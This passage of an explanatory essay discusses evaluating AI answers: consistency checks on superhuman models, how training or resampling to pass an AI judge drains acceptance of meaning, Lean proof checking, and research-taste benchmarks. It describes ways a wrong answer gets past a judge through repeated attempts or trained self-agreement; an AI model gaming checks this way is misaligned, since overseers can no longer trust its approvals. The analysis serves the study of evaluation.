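Inconsistent answers are stronger evidence of error than consistent answers are of correctness. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses inconsistency to find mistakes in decisions that people can't evaluate directly. A chess engine may play far better than any human, but if it gives opposite evaluations to two boards that are equivalent under the rules, at least one evaluation is wrong, even if nobody knows which. The paper reports such cases. It also reports that GPT-4 forecast sports records that got better and then worse again, which a record can't do. If a model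 predicts a 100-metre world record of 9.5 seconds for 2030 and 9.6 for 2035, at least one of the forecasts has to be wrong.

The third example depends on a human rule as well as on logic. An AI judge denied a defendant bail, then granted it when the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. This is a mistake if a worse record should never help a defendant. That rule seems safe to assume, but checks of this kind are reliable only if the rule they rely on is correct.

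Passing the checks does not prove that a model's answers are right. A chess engine that called every position a draw would never contradict itself, and neither would a forecaster who expected no record to fall again. The human simulator would pass too. Passing many varied checks is still some evidence in a model's favour if nobody trained it to pass them, because the model has avoided the errors that would have led to contradictions.

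### Choosing answers because they agree

That last condition matters because agreement loses value once people select or train for it. In the earlier formula, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/b, the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, acceptance triples the odds, so an answer with an even chance of being right rises to 75%. If the model is then trained to agree with itself until the rates are 99% and 90%, acceptance raises the odds by only a tenth, and the same answer reaches 52%. The model agrees with itself more often, but its agreement now carries almost no information about whether an answer is right. Something like this may have happened in consistency fine-tuning, where accuracy on some tasks fell while consistency kept rising.

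Selection has a similar effect without any training. Say a model can't solve a problem at all, and its judge accepts 11% of wrong answers, as o3's three stages did on exam questions. If the model keeps trying until an answer passes, the chance that a wrong one gets through within n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.11)ⁿ,

provided the verdicts on different attempts are independent. For one attempt this is 11%, and for twenty it is 90%. Someone who sees only the successful attempt may be impressed by an approval that was nearly certain to come. A second model as judge lowers the rate, but less than one would hope if the two models' errors are correlated.

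### Evidence from outside the model

A proof checker doesn't have this weakness. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof is a piece of code, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the argument sounds, who or what wrote it, or whether the model thinks it is correct. Barring a bug in the checker, the false acceptance rate for proofs is zero, so the formula above gives zero for any number of attempts. Even if a model submits a million failed proofs before one passes, the one that passes is still a proof.

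People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they wanted. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a careless translation can turn a hard problem into a trivial one. Nie and colleagues mention Lean as a more powerful check but left it out because they wanted a screen that would work for all their questions. Identifying a half-remembered novel, for instance, requires someone to find the book, which a proof checker can't do.

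In the empirical sciences, the outside evidence comes from running the experiment. *rTaste* (2026) had AI agents read a new research paper, propose five inexpensive follow-up experiments, predict the results and choose the best of the five. The agents' predictions were better than a simple base rate, but their own reading and searching didn't make those predictions measurably better than the ones the same model made when used only as a judge. There was also no evidence that the experiment they chose was better than the first one they had written down, so an agent's preference for its own proposal was a poor substitute for trying it.

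Some judgements can't be settled by a checker or a quick experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Finding the true answer might take years of research, so the benchmark uses experienced researchers' opinions instead. At first, these researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores, then kept only confident judgements with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on these 77% of the time.

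The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were close to chance, although both were among the leading models on other tasks. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Fable 5 agreed with 69% of the labels on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was written for.

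A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model used little reasoning and no web search. More time might change both scores, but the benchmark would still measure agreement with experts. A model that judged research better than the experts would lose a point whenever it was right and they were wrong.
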